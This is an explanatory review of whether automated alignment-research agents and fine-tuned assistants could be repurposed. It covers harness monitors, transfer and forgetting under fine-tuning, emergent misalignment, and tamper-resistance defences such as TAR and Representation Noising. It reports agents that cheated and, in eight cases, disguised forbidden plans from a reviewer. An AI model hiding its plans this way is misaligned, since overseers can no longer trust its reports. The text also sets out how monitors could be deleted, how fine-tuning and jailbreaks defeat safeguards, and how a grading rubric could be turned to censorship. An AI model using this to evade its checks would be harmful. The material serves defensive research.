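The monitor reads every program before it runs, so it is an obvious place to enforce limits on use, but its current rules are meant to ensure that the score is valid. They forbid an agent to train on benchmark data, write the training answers itself or use a larger model to generate data. None of them restricts the purpose of the training. A capabilities researcher would want to keep the rule about benchmark data but would probably drop the others, because training on a stronger model's outputs is often a quick way to improve a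 weaker one.

A developer could add a rule that rejects any program not meant for alignment. The monitor would have to judge purpose from code, and the code for raising a mathematics score may look much like the code for protecting it. Agents also occasionally misdescribe their plans. Chen and colleagues found 39 cheating attempts among the 1,601 methods, and in eight of them the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of those eight reached the top three in its run. Anyone who runs their own copy of the harness can also delete the rule.

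### Changing the model and the score in practice

Chen and colleagues made one such change themselves. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Opus 4.8 is slightly stronger than Sonnet 5 by one index of general ability. The researchers replaced the public benchmarks with Petri, added checks against side effects, and allowed Sonnet to create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 scores 72% on the same measure.

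The approach still worked after the researchers changed the agent, the model it trained and the scoring method. The new goal was still a safety goal, and the result covers only the ten failures they measured. But fine-tuning a leading model before release is a central part of a developer's ordinary business, and the agent came close to the company's own process on those ten failures. Replacing the safety audit with a test of programming skill would be a smaller technical change than the ones the researchers had already made.

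### Anthropic's earlier agents

An earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used an even simpler setup. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for ways to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The weak model, with half a billion weights, judged which of two chat responses was better, and the agents had to use those unreliable judgements to train a model with 4 billion weights. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

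Wen and colleagues found that the agents did better with less structure. A fixed sequence of steps held them back, while a vague starting direction for each agent helped. Someone adapting the agents for another purpose would therefore have little to remove beyond the datasets and the score. The problem they worked on also matters outside alignment, because anyone training a model on unreliable data would like to get more out of it. Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset about which chat responses are more helpful, and got an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best method carried over to other small-scale tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. In both tasks, the model judged whether an answer was correct.

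A3, the agent by Zhang and colleagues, has more steps designed around safety. It starts from one example of unwanted behaviour and proposes explanations of why the prompt produced it. For each explanation, it writes 20 harmful requests and 20 similar but harmless ones, so that the model learns to tell them apart. A second agent then uses a log of earlier attempts to choose the fine-tuning settings and the mix of training data. On an outside test of sycophancy, A3 lowered the failure rate of Qwen-2.5-7B from 68% to 42%, with almost no loss on two tests of general ability.

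The first half of A3 would need rewriting for capabilities research, where there is no harmful request to start from. The second half, which chooses training settings, would not need rewriting because choosing settings is a general skill. It is also a valuable one. When Zhang and colleagues took the settings they had hand-picked for Qwen and reused them on a Llama model, the Llama model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 46% to 12%.

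The code for A3 and for Wen and colleagues' agents is public too, and Chen and colleagues released the benchmarks along with their harness. A user who wants to give any of these systems another goal can therefore start from a working example.

### Assistants fine-tuned on alignment texts

Earlier alignment assistants had their speciality in the model's weights instead. People fine-tuned a general language model on writing about alignment, such as the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection of the field's papers and online posts. A model trained this way picks up the field's vocabulary and some of its arguments, and a new instruction doesn't remove this speciality.

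Such an assistant may not be much harder to repurpose than Chen and colleagues' agents, because a user who wanted help with capabilities research could go back to the original model or fine-tune it on papers about that subject instead. The newer agents also need less of this fine-tuning, because they look up the literature when a run begins. Changing the subject then requires a different search but no retraining.

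### The same models in ordinary AI research

Two of the companies that make these general models have reported how much of their own AI research the models now do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and decide what to study.

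Both companies took their own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Its figure measures who leads the work, so it does not mean that research has become 26% faster. OpenAI's intern still needs a lot of help. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Even if these figures are too high, capabilities researchers who already use the models heavily would gain little from an alignment team's harness. The public release helps people outside the two companies more, because it gives them a tested design. Even their advantage may not last long, since Wen and colleagues got good results with just a sandbox, a shared forum and a few tools.

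### What happens to the methods afterwards

An alignment assistant also produces things that other people can use, such as training methods and datasets. In *Position*, a 2026 paper on alignment methods as tools for censorship, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that these methods work for whatever values someone chooses. The training that makes a model refuse to give instructions for making bombs can also make it refuse to discuss a historical event.

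Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people at the expense of a model's users. Their strongest example is from China. The country's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to test their models on between 20,000 and 70,000 questions and to prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 that the models must refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, decline to discuss the 1989 massacre in Tiananmen Square. Ball and Hackemann also include misuse by private companies, and cite Elon Musk's public promises to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model.

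In these cases, people deliberately applied alignment methods without an automated researcher. A3 suggests how one could be used. In one A3 test, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen to present several views on political questions without taking sides, which raised its score on an outside test of neutrality from 45.7% to 70.4%. A model judged the answers against a written description of the expected response. A user could rewrite that description to favour a ruling party and leave the other steps much as they are, provided the models involved complied.

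Ball and Hackemann focus on governments and the largest developers, partly because others who fine-tune models have limited resources and reach. Automated researchers make limited resources less of an obstacle. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's use of Claude, compared with $150 for a human researcher. A small group with cheap agents would still lack millions of users, but a government or large company already has that reach. It could apply a published method for making refusals more reliable without using the assistant that discovered it.

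## Experiments on what fine-tuning adds and carries over

Chen and colleagues used Claude without fine-tuning it for alignment research, so nothing in its weights confined it to that work. A developer could instead fine-tune a model on alignment tasks and hope that its other abilities fade. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would involve training a model on alignment research and then measuring what it could no longer do. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with Python code, arithmetic, French and other subjects that are easier to control.

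### How much a model brings from pretraining

A fine-tuned model owes much of its skill to what it learned earlier. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much by training some models only on Python and others on ordinary text first. They defined the "effective data transferred", *D*_T, as the additional Python that a model trained only on Python would need to match a pretrained model of the same size. When there was little Python to train on, the results fitted a short formula:

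$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here *D*_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data, and *N* is the number of weights, excluding the vocabulary and position embeddings. For models pretrained on text, *k* is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a *D*_T of 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38, or about 142 million characters. Training on ordinary text was therefore equivalent to training on about 475 times as much Python as was used in fine-tuning. The paper's graph of this case puts the figure nearer 1,000, so the formula is only a rough guide for any single model.

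With ten times as much Python, *D*_T rises by only half, so its ratio to the amount of Python falls from 475 to about 72. Making the model ten times larger multiplies *D*_T by 2.4. Related pretraining helps more. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, *k* rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. This gives a *D*_T of about 546 million characters for the same small model, nearly four times the earlier figure.

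If pretraining helps with alignment research as it did with Python, an assistant fine-tuned on a modest set of alignment tasks gets most of its skill from its base model, and anyone who trains the same base model for something else also gets a head start. But Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target subject, and they measured how well a model predicts text, which is much simpler than doing research. Pretraining could also hurt performance. When Python data was plentiful, small models pretrained on ordinary text ended up worse than those trained on Python from the start.

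A later paper, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), includes the amount of pretraining in the formula for the loss:

$$L = (G + A\,p^{-\alpha})\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

In this formula, *p* is the amount of pretraining, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants. As *p* grows, the term with *A* shrinks toward zero but *G* stays, leaving a part of the loss that only fine-tuning data can reduce. When *G* is small, almost all of the reduction in loss comes from pretraining. *G* is probably similar for alignment research and capabilities research because they share so many tasks, but nobody has measured it for either.

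### What changes inside the model

These formulas describe how easily a model learns something new, but not what happens to the abilities it already had. Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied this in networks small enough for their inner workings to be analyzed (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023). They pretrained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding one.

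The fine-tuned model seems to have kept its ability to count *a*s and added a step on top, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". When they deleted 5 to 15 of its neurons, the model went back to counting *a*s and became worse at counting *b*s. They also trained a linear probe, a simple program that finds information in a network's internal signals, and in most cases it could still find the number of *a*s. Larger training steps sometimes changed the underlying ability too, so the result applies best to fine-tuning with small steps.

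Jain and colleagues then tried a setup closer to a developer's situation. They pretrained small language models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. For comparison, they pretrained another model on stories without twists. One of the fine-tuned models and the comparison model both put a twist in 12% of their stories, so they would have scored the same on a test of behaviour. The researchers then trained these two models to write twists.

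| Training steps | Model that had learned twists and stopped writing them | Model pretrained without twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The fine-tuned model recovered much faster than the comparison model, which is good evidence that it had kept the ability. The comparison model caught up by 3,000 steps, so in this case leaving something out of pretraining only delayed learning it, though a plot twist in a children's story is easy to learn.

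Fine-tuning can also improve a model's performance on tasks that are not in the fine-tuning data. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) described seven boxes and their contents to Llama-7B, then asked it what was in one of them. The original model got 66% right, while two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic got 82%.

To find out why, Prakash and colleagues looked for the parts of the original model that do this task. They found 72 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another, that could match the whole model's accuracy by themselves. The heads track where in the text the right box appears. In the arithmetic models, the same 72 heads alone scored 72% or 73%, which is 88 to 89% of the full models' accuracy. When the researchers copied signals from these heads in a fine-tuned model into the original Llama, the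 original got better at the task, apparently because arithmetic training had improved a mechanism that was already there.

However, the arithmetic models' own circuits for the task had 175 heads and included roughly all of the original 72. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) puts more emphasis on such changes. It found that fine-tuning added and removed many connections between components, mostly in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), researchers who keep or remove whole components also keep connections that may not belong to the circuit, which makes the circuit look more accurate than it is. Prakash and colleagues worked with whole heads, so their 88 to 89% may be too high.

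The later work therefore shows that fine-tuning can change much of a model's internal mechanisms rather than only adding a thin layer on top. But none of these experiments suggests that learning a new task removes the mechanisms for old ones.

### Whether training in one field helps in another

An assistant trained on alignment tasks might get worse at other work, stay the same or improve. The best-controlled comparison comes from mathematics. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct worked solutions by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right.

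| Average score (%) on four tests of | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved performance in mathematics by similar amounts but affected other skills very differently. On a programming test, supervised fine-tuning lowered the original model's score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 69.2% to 42.3%, and reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

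Huan and colleagues summarise this with a "transferability index", the average relative gain on another group of tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$TI = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other field}}}{\Delta R_{\text{maths}}} \times 100$$

For tasks that need little reasoning, the index was +29.3 after reinforcement learning and −41.2 after supervised fine-tuning. Relative gains can mislead when the base score is very low. Much of the rise in "other reasoning" comes from one planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7% and every fine-tuned version scored over 65%. Some of that gap may be because the base model didn't give its answers in the required format.

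A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning trains the model on text it wrote itself, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate another model's writing. Huan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning moved the model's next-word probabilities much further from the original than reinforcement learning did.

The paper describes the falling scores as forgetting, but one of its results makes it hard to rule out other explanations, such as a change in answering style.

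The researchers also measured how far the model's internal signals had moved on tasks that need little reasoning. The shift was almost the same after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions (38.2) as after reinforcement learning (36.9), yet one model scored 21.1% on those tasks and the other 53.2%. The measure is crude, but it suggests that the weaker model may have kept more of its ability than its scores show.

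Later work finds a smaller gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the poor transfer from supervised training in mathematics when training was short, but found a different result with longer training. It concludes that transfer depends on the combination of training procedure, data and model ability. According to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), supervised fine-tuning can transfer as well as reinforcement learning given enough data from a suitable source. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) still finds a difference on tasks far from the training task, where the gains from reinforcement learning shrank but stayed positive, while those from imitating reference solutions were close to zero or negative.

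Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at tasks it wasn't trained on. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in one simulated setting and tested them in another. After training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, an agent's success rate in a simulated online shop fell by 56.4%. Training in the shop lowered success at household tasks by 58.1%. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand reduced these falls to 11.2% and 22.4%. The larger falls are only weak evidence that a developer could keep an alignment research assistant narrow, because alignment research has far more in common with capabilities research than pushing boxes has with shopping.

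Skills closer to an assistant's work tend to carry over. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model practised predicting how a command line would respond to an agent's actions, and its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It also improved at predicting the results of software engineering (52.0 to 63.5), web search (20.2 to 32.0) and calls to outside tools (53.5 to 58.5), none of which it had practised. These scores measure how well the model predicts what a tool will do rather than how well it uses the tool, though an agent needs both skills.

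*Terminal-Universe* (2026) tested agents on a set of command-line tasks. Training on about 10,300 records of software engineering raised Qwen3.5-27B's average score from 47.0% to 50.0%. The gain is small given that the model's results before this training varied by two to four points, but it appeared with both harnesses tested.

The experiment closest to actual research is in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). A language model extracted research goals from published papers, along with a checklist of what a good plan for each goal should contain. The model in training then wrote plans, and a copy of it with access to the checklist graded them. The training improved plans in machine learning, medicine and a range of other sciences, and the paper reports significant transfer from one field to another. To evaluate the results, human experts judged the machine-learning plans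 and other AI models judged the plans in other fields, but nobody carried out the plans. Still, if learning to plan medical research helps a model plan research in other sciences, learning to plan alignment experiments very likely helps it plan other machine-learning experiments.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

A tendency that a model learns from fine-tuning on one task can also appear in very different tasks. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes without telling the user. The resulting model also behaved badly when asked about things unrelated to code. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment". One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and fine-tuning on covert sabotage makes it more likely to imitate a generally malicious one.

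*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes the same effect in a model other than GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice rather than code. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then took a pattern of internal signals associated with honesty in the original model and added it to the fine-tuned one. The honesty score rose to 74.6–79.4%, depending on the method, and misaligned answers fell to 20.8–24.2%. The fine-tuning had evidently left the model's internal representation of honesty usable.

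How far the change spreads is hard to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment was broad but uneven across test questions. None of the training schedules they tried clearly improved the model's behavior elsewhere while teaching the narrow task equally well. The original model's internal response to a question helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it, so part of the unevenness predated the harmful training.

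*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is the most useful check on these findings. It reproduced emergent misalignment but found it brittle. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Minor features of a dataset can therefore determine whether a change in behavior looks permanent.

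A small 2026 test, which its testers call a proof of concept, bears on repurposing for state use. It followed a dispute over whether the US military could use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The testers fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion weights on three sets of 3,000 conversations and had GPT-4o grade its answers to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated 0.25% of the original model's answers as misaligned. After training on conversations that strongly disregarded privacy, the rate rose to 11.25%. A milder privacy set left it at 0.25%, and a set that encouraged rash independent action brought it to zero. That last set had nothing specifically to do with weapons, so the test gives some support to the worry about surveillance but doesn't support the one about weapons.

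For an alignment assistant, the risk comes from work that requires bad examples. Learning to write deceptive text for a lie detector, or jailbreaks for testing defences, might also change what the assistant tends to do in other tasks, and perhaps make it willing to do things its developer had trained it to refuse. The same could happen if someone else retrained it for a harmful job. In both cases, the assistant would be no less capable than before.

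### Forgetting and suppression

When a fine-tuned model stops doing something, it may have lost the ability (forgetting) or only stopped using it (suppression). In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that both happen, but suppression happens much faster. They pretrained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in six ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon produced the other three very rarely. But when those expansions appeared in a text, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next nearly as well as possible. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

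Luo and colleagues' explanation starts from the learning rate η, which sets how far each training step moves a weight. If the steps keep pushing in the same direction, *t* steps move the weight a distance of about η*t*. If they vary at random, they partly cancel and the distance grows only as η√*t*. Suppression comes from a steady push away from the unwanted outputs, and forgetting from an accumulation of random movements, so the time each takes depends differently on the learning rate:

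$$t_{\text{suppression}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{forgetting}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Cutting the learning rate to a third should make suppression take three times as many steps and forgetting nine times as many. Results at three learning rates fitted this pattern. If the same rule held for OLMo 2, the 30 times smaller peak learning rate in fine-tuning would make suppression take 30 times as many steps and forgetting 900 times as many, leaving a long period in which an ability is hidden but intact.

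Luo and colleagues saw a similar order of events in a model pretrained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but until about step 100, a little French was enough to bring the language back immediately. After that, its internal representation of French began to decay, and relearning became much harder. In tests of formatting habits in two larger programming models, this gap between losing the behavior and losing the representation appeared only in some cases. All of this work used supervised fine-tuning.

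A model can recover lost facts without seeing them again. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on facts about new people, with answers (home towns, employers and so on) drawn from a separate list. Its recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. The training had at first pushed all its answers towards the new list. When the researchers subtracted this common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline.

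They repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on ordinary text. Recall of real facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products. Even in the product case, removing a single direction from the change in each table of weights brought back most of the old facts, which shows that a model can score low on recall and still retain much of its knowledge. This repair would help little in repurposing an assistant, because it requires the weights from before fine-tuning, and anyone who has those can use the original model.

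A developer who wants an ability to disappear could train for longer, with larger steps. Luo and colleagues found that weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, can also speed up forgetting. But random drift erodes any knowledge that the training data doesn't exercise, whether or not it is dangerous. For an alignment assistant, that could include the psychology and computer security that some alignment research needs. Developers normally try to avoid such losses, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that they often can by mixing in text that the model generated itself, provided the model is large enough. Most of the paper's experiments used models with fewer than 50 million weights.

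Making a model into an alignment assistant therefore probably suppresses some unrelated abilities without removing them. An assistant might stop writing good French or answering questions about chemistry, then recover both abilities after a little training. Capabilities research is different because it requires mostly the same skills as alignment work. Fine-tuning on alignment tasks would exercise the assistant's programming, handling of training runs and judgement of results, so these skills should not fade and may well improve.

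Low scores on other tasks would not be enough to prove that a developer has built a narrow assistant. Jain and colleagues' experiment with plot twists offers a better test, in which the developer briefly retrains the assistant on a skill it seems to lack and checks whether it learns much faster than a model that never had the skill. If it does, the ability was still there. For a large model, this test would be expensive because it requires pretraining a second model, and it would cover only the skills the developer thought to check.

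Whether a model keeps its old abilities is least certain after long reinforcement learning. The studies that looked for hidden abilities mostly used small models and supervised fine-tuning, while the makers of frontier models now spend far more on reinforcement learning. The agents whose success rate in the online shop fell by more than half may have forgotten how to shop, or they may still know how but no longer do it well. Success rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

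## Training a model to resist being fine-tuned for a blocked task

Fine-tuning tends to suppress abilities without removing them, so further fine-tuning can quickly bring them back. Several research groups have tried to alter a finished model so that this later training fails or is at least harder. They choose a blocked task, which the developer wants no one to train the model for, and a wanted task, which the model should still do well. They assume the attacker has the weights and can therefore delete a filter or ignore a licence, but any training the attacker does has to start from the weights as the developer left them.

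### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed a demanding standard for a block: someone who wants the model for the blocked task should do no better by fine-tuning it than by starting from random weights. For an attacker with *n* training examples, the advantage of having the pretrained model is

$$E_n(\theta) = \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

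Here *D*_n is the set of examples, *f* is a fine-tuning method, *M* is the resulting score, θ is the pretrained weights and θ_r is random weights. In both terms, the attacker uses the best method they can find. For example, if fine-tuning the pretrained model reached 80% and training from random weights reached 65%, the advantage would be 15 points. The block succeeds if the advantage is zero or negative.

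Henderson and colleagues call this raising the data cost, since the attacker has to collect more examples to reach the same score. When examples are easy to collect, even a model with random weights may eventually learn the task, and pretraining saves computing. For that case, they define the compute cost as the computing needed to reach a given score from random weights minus the computing needed from the pretrained weights. Their experiment tests only the data cost.

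Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, consists of two nested loops. The inner loop takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on the blocked task for *K* steps, as an attacker would, noting the loss along the way. The outer loop then goes back to the weights from before this imitation attack and changes them:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\left(\ell_d - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_h^{(k)}\right)$$

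The loss on the wanted task is ℓ_d, and ℓ_h^(k) is the loss on the blocked task after *k* steps of the imitation attack. The update lowers the whole expression, which raises the attacker's loss because the second term has a minus sign. Without the first term, the easiest way to raise that loss would be to ruin the model. After many rounds, fine-tuning the resulting weights in the usual way should not make the model useful for the blocked task.

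The imitation attacker has to be strong, or the block will stop only weak attackers. The outer loop therefore also trains the attacker's output layer and step size to help the attack succeed. On questions with two possible answers, raising the loss can produce a model that is always wrong, and an attacker could then reverse its answers. To prevent this, Henderson and colleagues let the imitation attacker readjust its outputs before they measure the loss.

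The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The wanted task was to name the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. All the pronouns were first replaced with "they", because otherwise even a model with random weights could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after training on ten examples, and the pretrained model would have had almost no advantage to remove.

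The block took 50,000 rounds of training. The researchers then attacked the model themselves, using up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and 50 attempts to find good settings, and repeated this search six times. The blocked model learned to identify gender about as well as a model with random weights, regardless of the amount of data, and it still identified professions well. Imitating 16 steps of fine-tuning in the inner loop was enough to get close to this result. An older method, which removes information about gender from the model without imitating fine-tuning, made no apparent difference to the attack.

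The demonstration is clean, but it covers only a tiny model and one pair of tasks. The developer also has to know the harmful use in advance and collect examples of it. Henderson and colleagues left stronger forms of fine-tuning to later work.

### TAR and the blocking of expert knowledge

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights, using a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They blocked biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, each in a separate model. They measured what a model knew with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Its questions cover expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous itself.

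TAR has two stages. The first installs an ordinary safeguard, which trains the model to turn text from the blocked field into random internal signals. The second makes the safeguard hard to undo by minimising

$$\lambda_{TR}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(\theta)$$

In the first part, attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and *L*_TR is low when that model is still useless in the blocked field. The second part preserves the model's other abilities. It is the ordinary loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's internal signals on that text now and before this stage began. The two λs weight the two parts.

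Following Henderson and colleagues, *L*_TR would be the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this worked badly on a large model. The attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell again, so the defence would barely hinder an attacker who kept training. They instead rewarded high entropy, training the model to spread its probability as evenly as possible over all possible next tokens after the attack. With this change, the imitation attacker made no progress at any point in its run.

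Imitating attacks on a model of this size takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Tamirisa and colleagues treated the change an attack makes as a fixed addition to the weights, which avoids working backwards through every step. They also ran one 64-step attack and treated points along the way as separate, shorter attacks. When they compared imitated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, the more steps the imitation had, the longer the finished model resisted attack.

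They then tested the biosecurity model against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, and the other two models against 24.

| Score (%) | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked field, original model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Blocked field, TAR before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| Blocked field, TAR after attacks (average) | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
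| Blocked field, best of four other methods after attacks | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| General knowledge, original model | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, TAR before attack | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

The biosecurity result is the most impressive, because the original model had the most knowledge in that area and the other methods lost nearly all their effect. Both stages contributed. The ordinary safeguard alone lowered the biosecurity score to 27.3%, but attacks raised it back to 61.6%. With the second stage alone, the score was still 47.3% before any attack.

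The training also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. Tamirisa and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by changing λ_TR. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on general knowledge, but attacks brought its score in the blocked field to 39.9% instead of 35.2%.

People who download an open-weight model usually want to fine-tune it for something harmless, so a block also has to allow this. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning blocked models on economics texts. The biosecurity model's score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemical security model's economics score rose from 58.6% to 62.8%, while its chemical security score fell from 28.4% to 27.5%. The blocks survived, but the fine-tuning was light and economics is very different from the blocked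 subjects.

They also used TAR to make refusals last, with much weaker results. After five kinds of attack, jailbreaks succeeded against the ordinary model 72.5% of the time and against the TAR version 63.9% of the time. The TAR version was also worse at conversation before any attack, scoring 6.3 on MT-Bench compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

### SOPHON and Representation Noising

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, also simulate the attacker, but they work with image models and aim to leave the attacker worse off than if they had started with random weights. Their method alternates between training the model to resist simulated attacks and training it normally on the wanted task. The main novelty is a set of losses whose corrections shrink as the model gets worse. With the usual loss, corrections are proportional to the error, so training that deliberately increases the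 error takes ever larger steps and becomes unstable. They blocked a classifier trained on ten classes of ImageNet photographs from learning CIFAR-10, another set of ten image classes. After 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 data, the original model reached about 85% accuracy, a model with random weights 62.7%, and the protected model at most 15.2%, where guessing gives 10%. Protection lowered accuracy on the wanted task from 99.6% to 96.2%. They had a similar result with an image generator blocked from learning to produce faces.

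In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) train the model without simulating an attacker. The model learns to keep its performance on harmless text, to do badly on harmful text, and to make its internal signals for harmful text close to random noise. The noise is meant to remove the information that an attacker's training would build on. It has to reach deep into the network, since the defence failed completely when the researchers left the first ten or so layers unchanged. Attacks with 1,000 or 10,000 examples raised the harmfulness score of an undefended Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, but raised the defended model's score to no more than 0.13. General ability hardly changed, and the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. However, Rosati and colleagues report that a more thorough attack can still succeed.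 They also report that the defence can fail if the attacker's harmful questions come from a different collection than the developer's, which matters because a developer will seldom know which examples an attacker will use.

### When the blocked work resembles the wanted work

None of these researchers tried to block capabilities research. Their blocked and wanted tasks were fairly easy to tell apart, such as biosecurity and general knowledge, or faces and everyday objects. For an alignment assistant, both the wanted and the blocked examples would include code for training runs and judgements about their results. The two parts of the objective would then push the same weights in opposite directions, and the λs would mostly determine whether alignment or capabilities research suffered more. TAR already lowers a model's general-knowledge score by more than ten points when the blocked field is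 biosecurity, even though most of what the model loses has little to do with biosecurity.

SOPHON offers a partial way around this. One of its loss functions blocks every classification task on a certain kind of image. Another blocks only one task but needs labelled examples. According to Deng and colleagues, a developer could use the second to stop a model from classifying faces by race while still letting it learn other things about faces. Blocking capabilities research this way would require labels that distinguish it from alignment research, but the code for the two is often hard to tell apart.

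TAR has a side effect that would be particularly awkward for alignment research. When the block holds against an attack, the attacked model also does badly at everything else. Tamirisa and colleagues see no harm in this, since preserving the model is the attacker's problem. But they warn that honest users must keep material from the blocked field out of their own fine-tuning data, or they may ruin their model too. If the blocked field were capabilities research, an alignment team's records of its own experiments would probably contain such material, so fine-tuning an assistant on them could ruin the assistant.

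Blocking looks better suited to harmful work outside AI research. An alignment assistant doesn't need expert knowledge of pathogens or toxic chemicals, and these are among the fields where TAR worked best. Cybersecurity is harder to block because some alignment research needs it.

### What happened when other people attacked the defences

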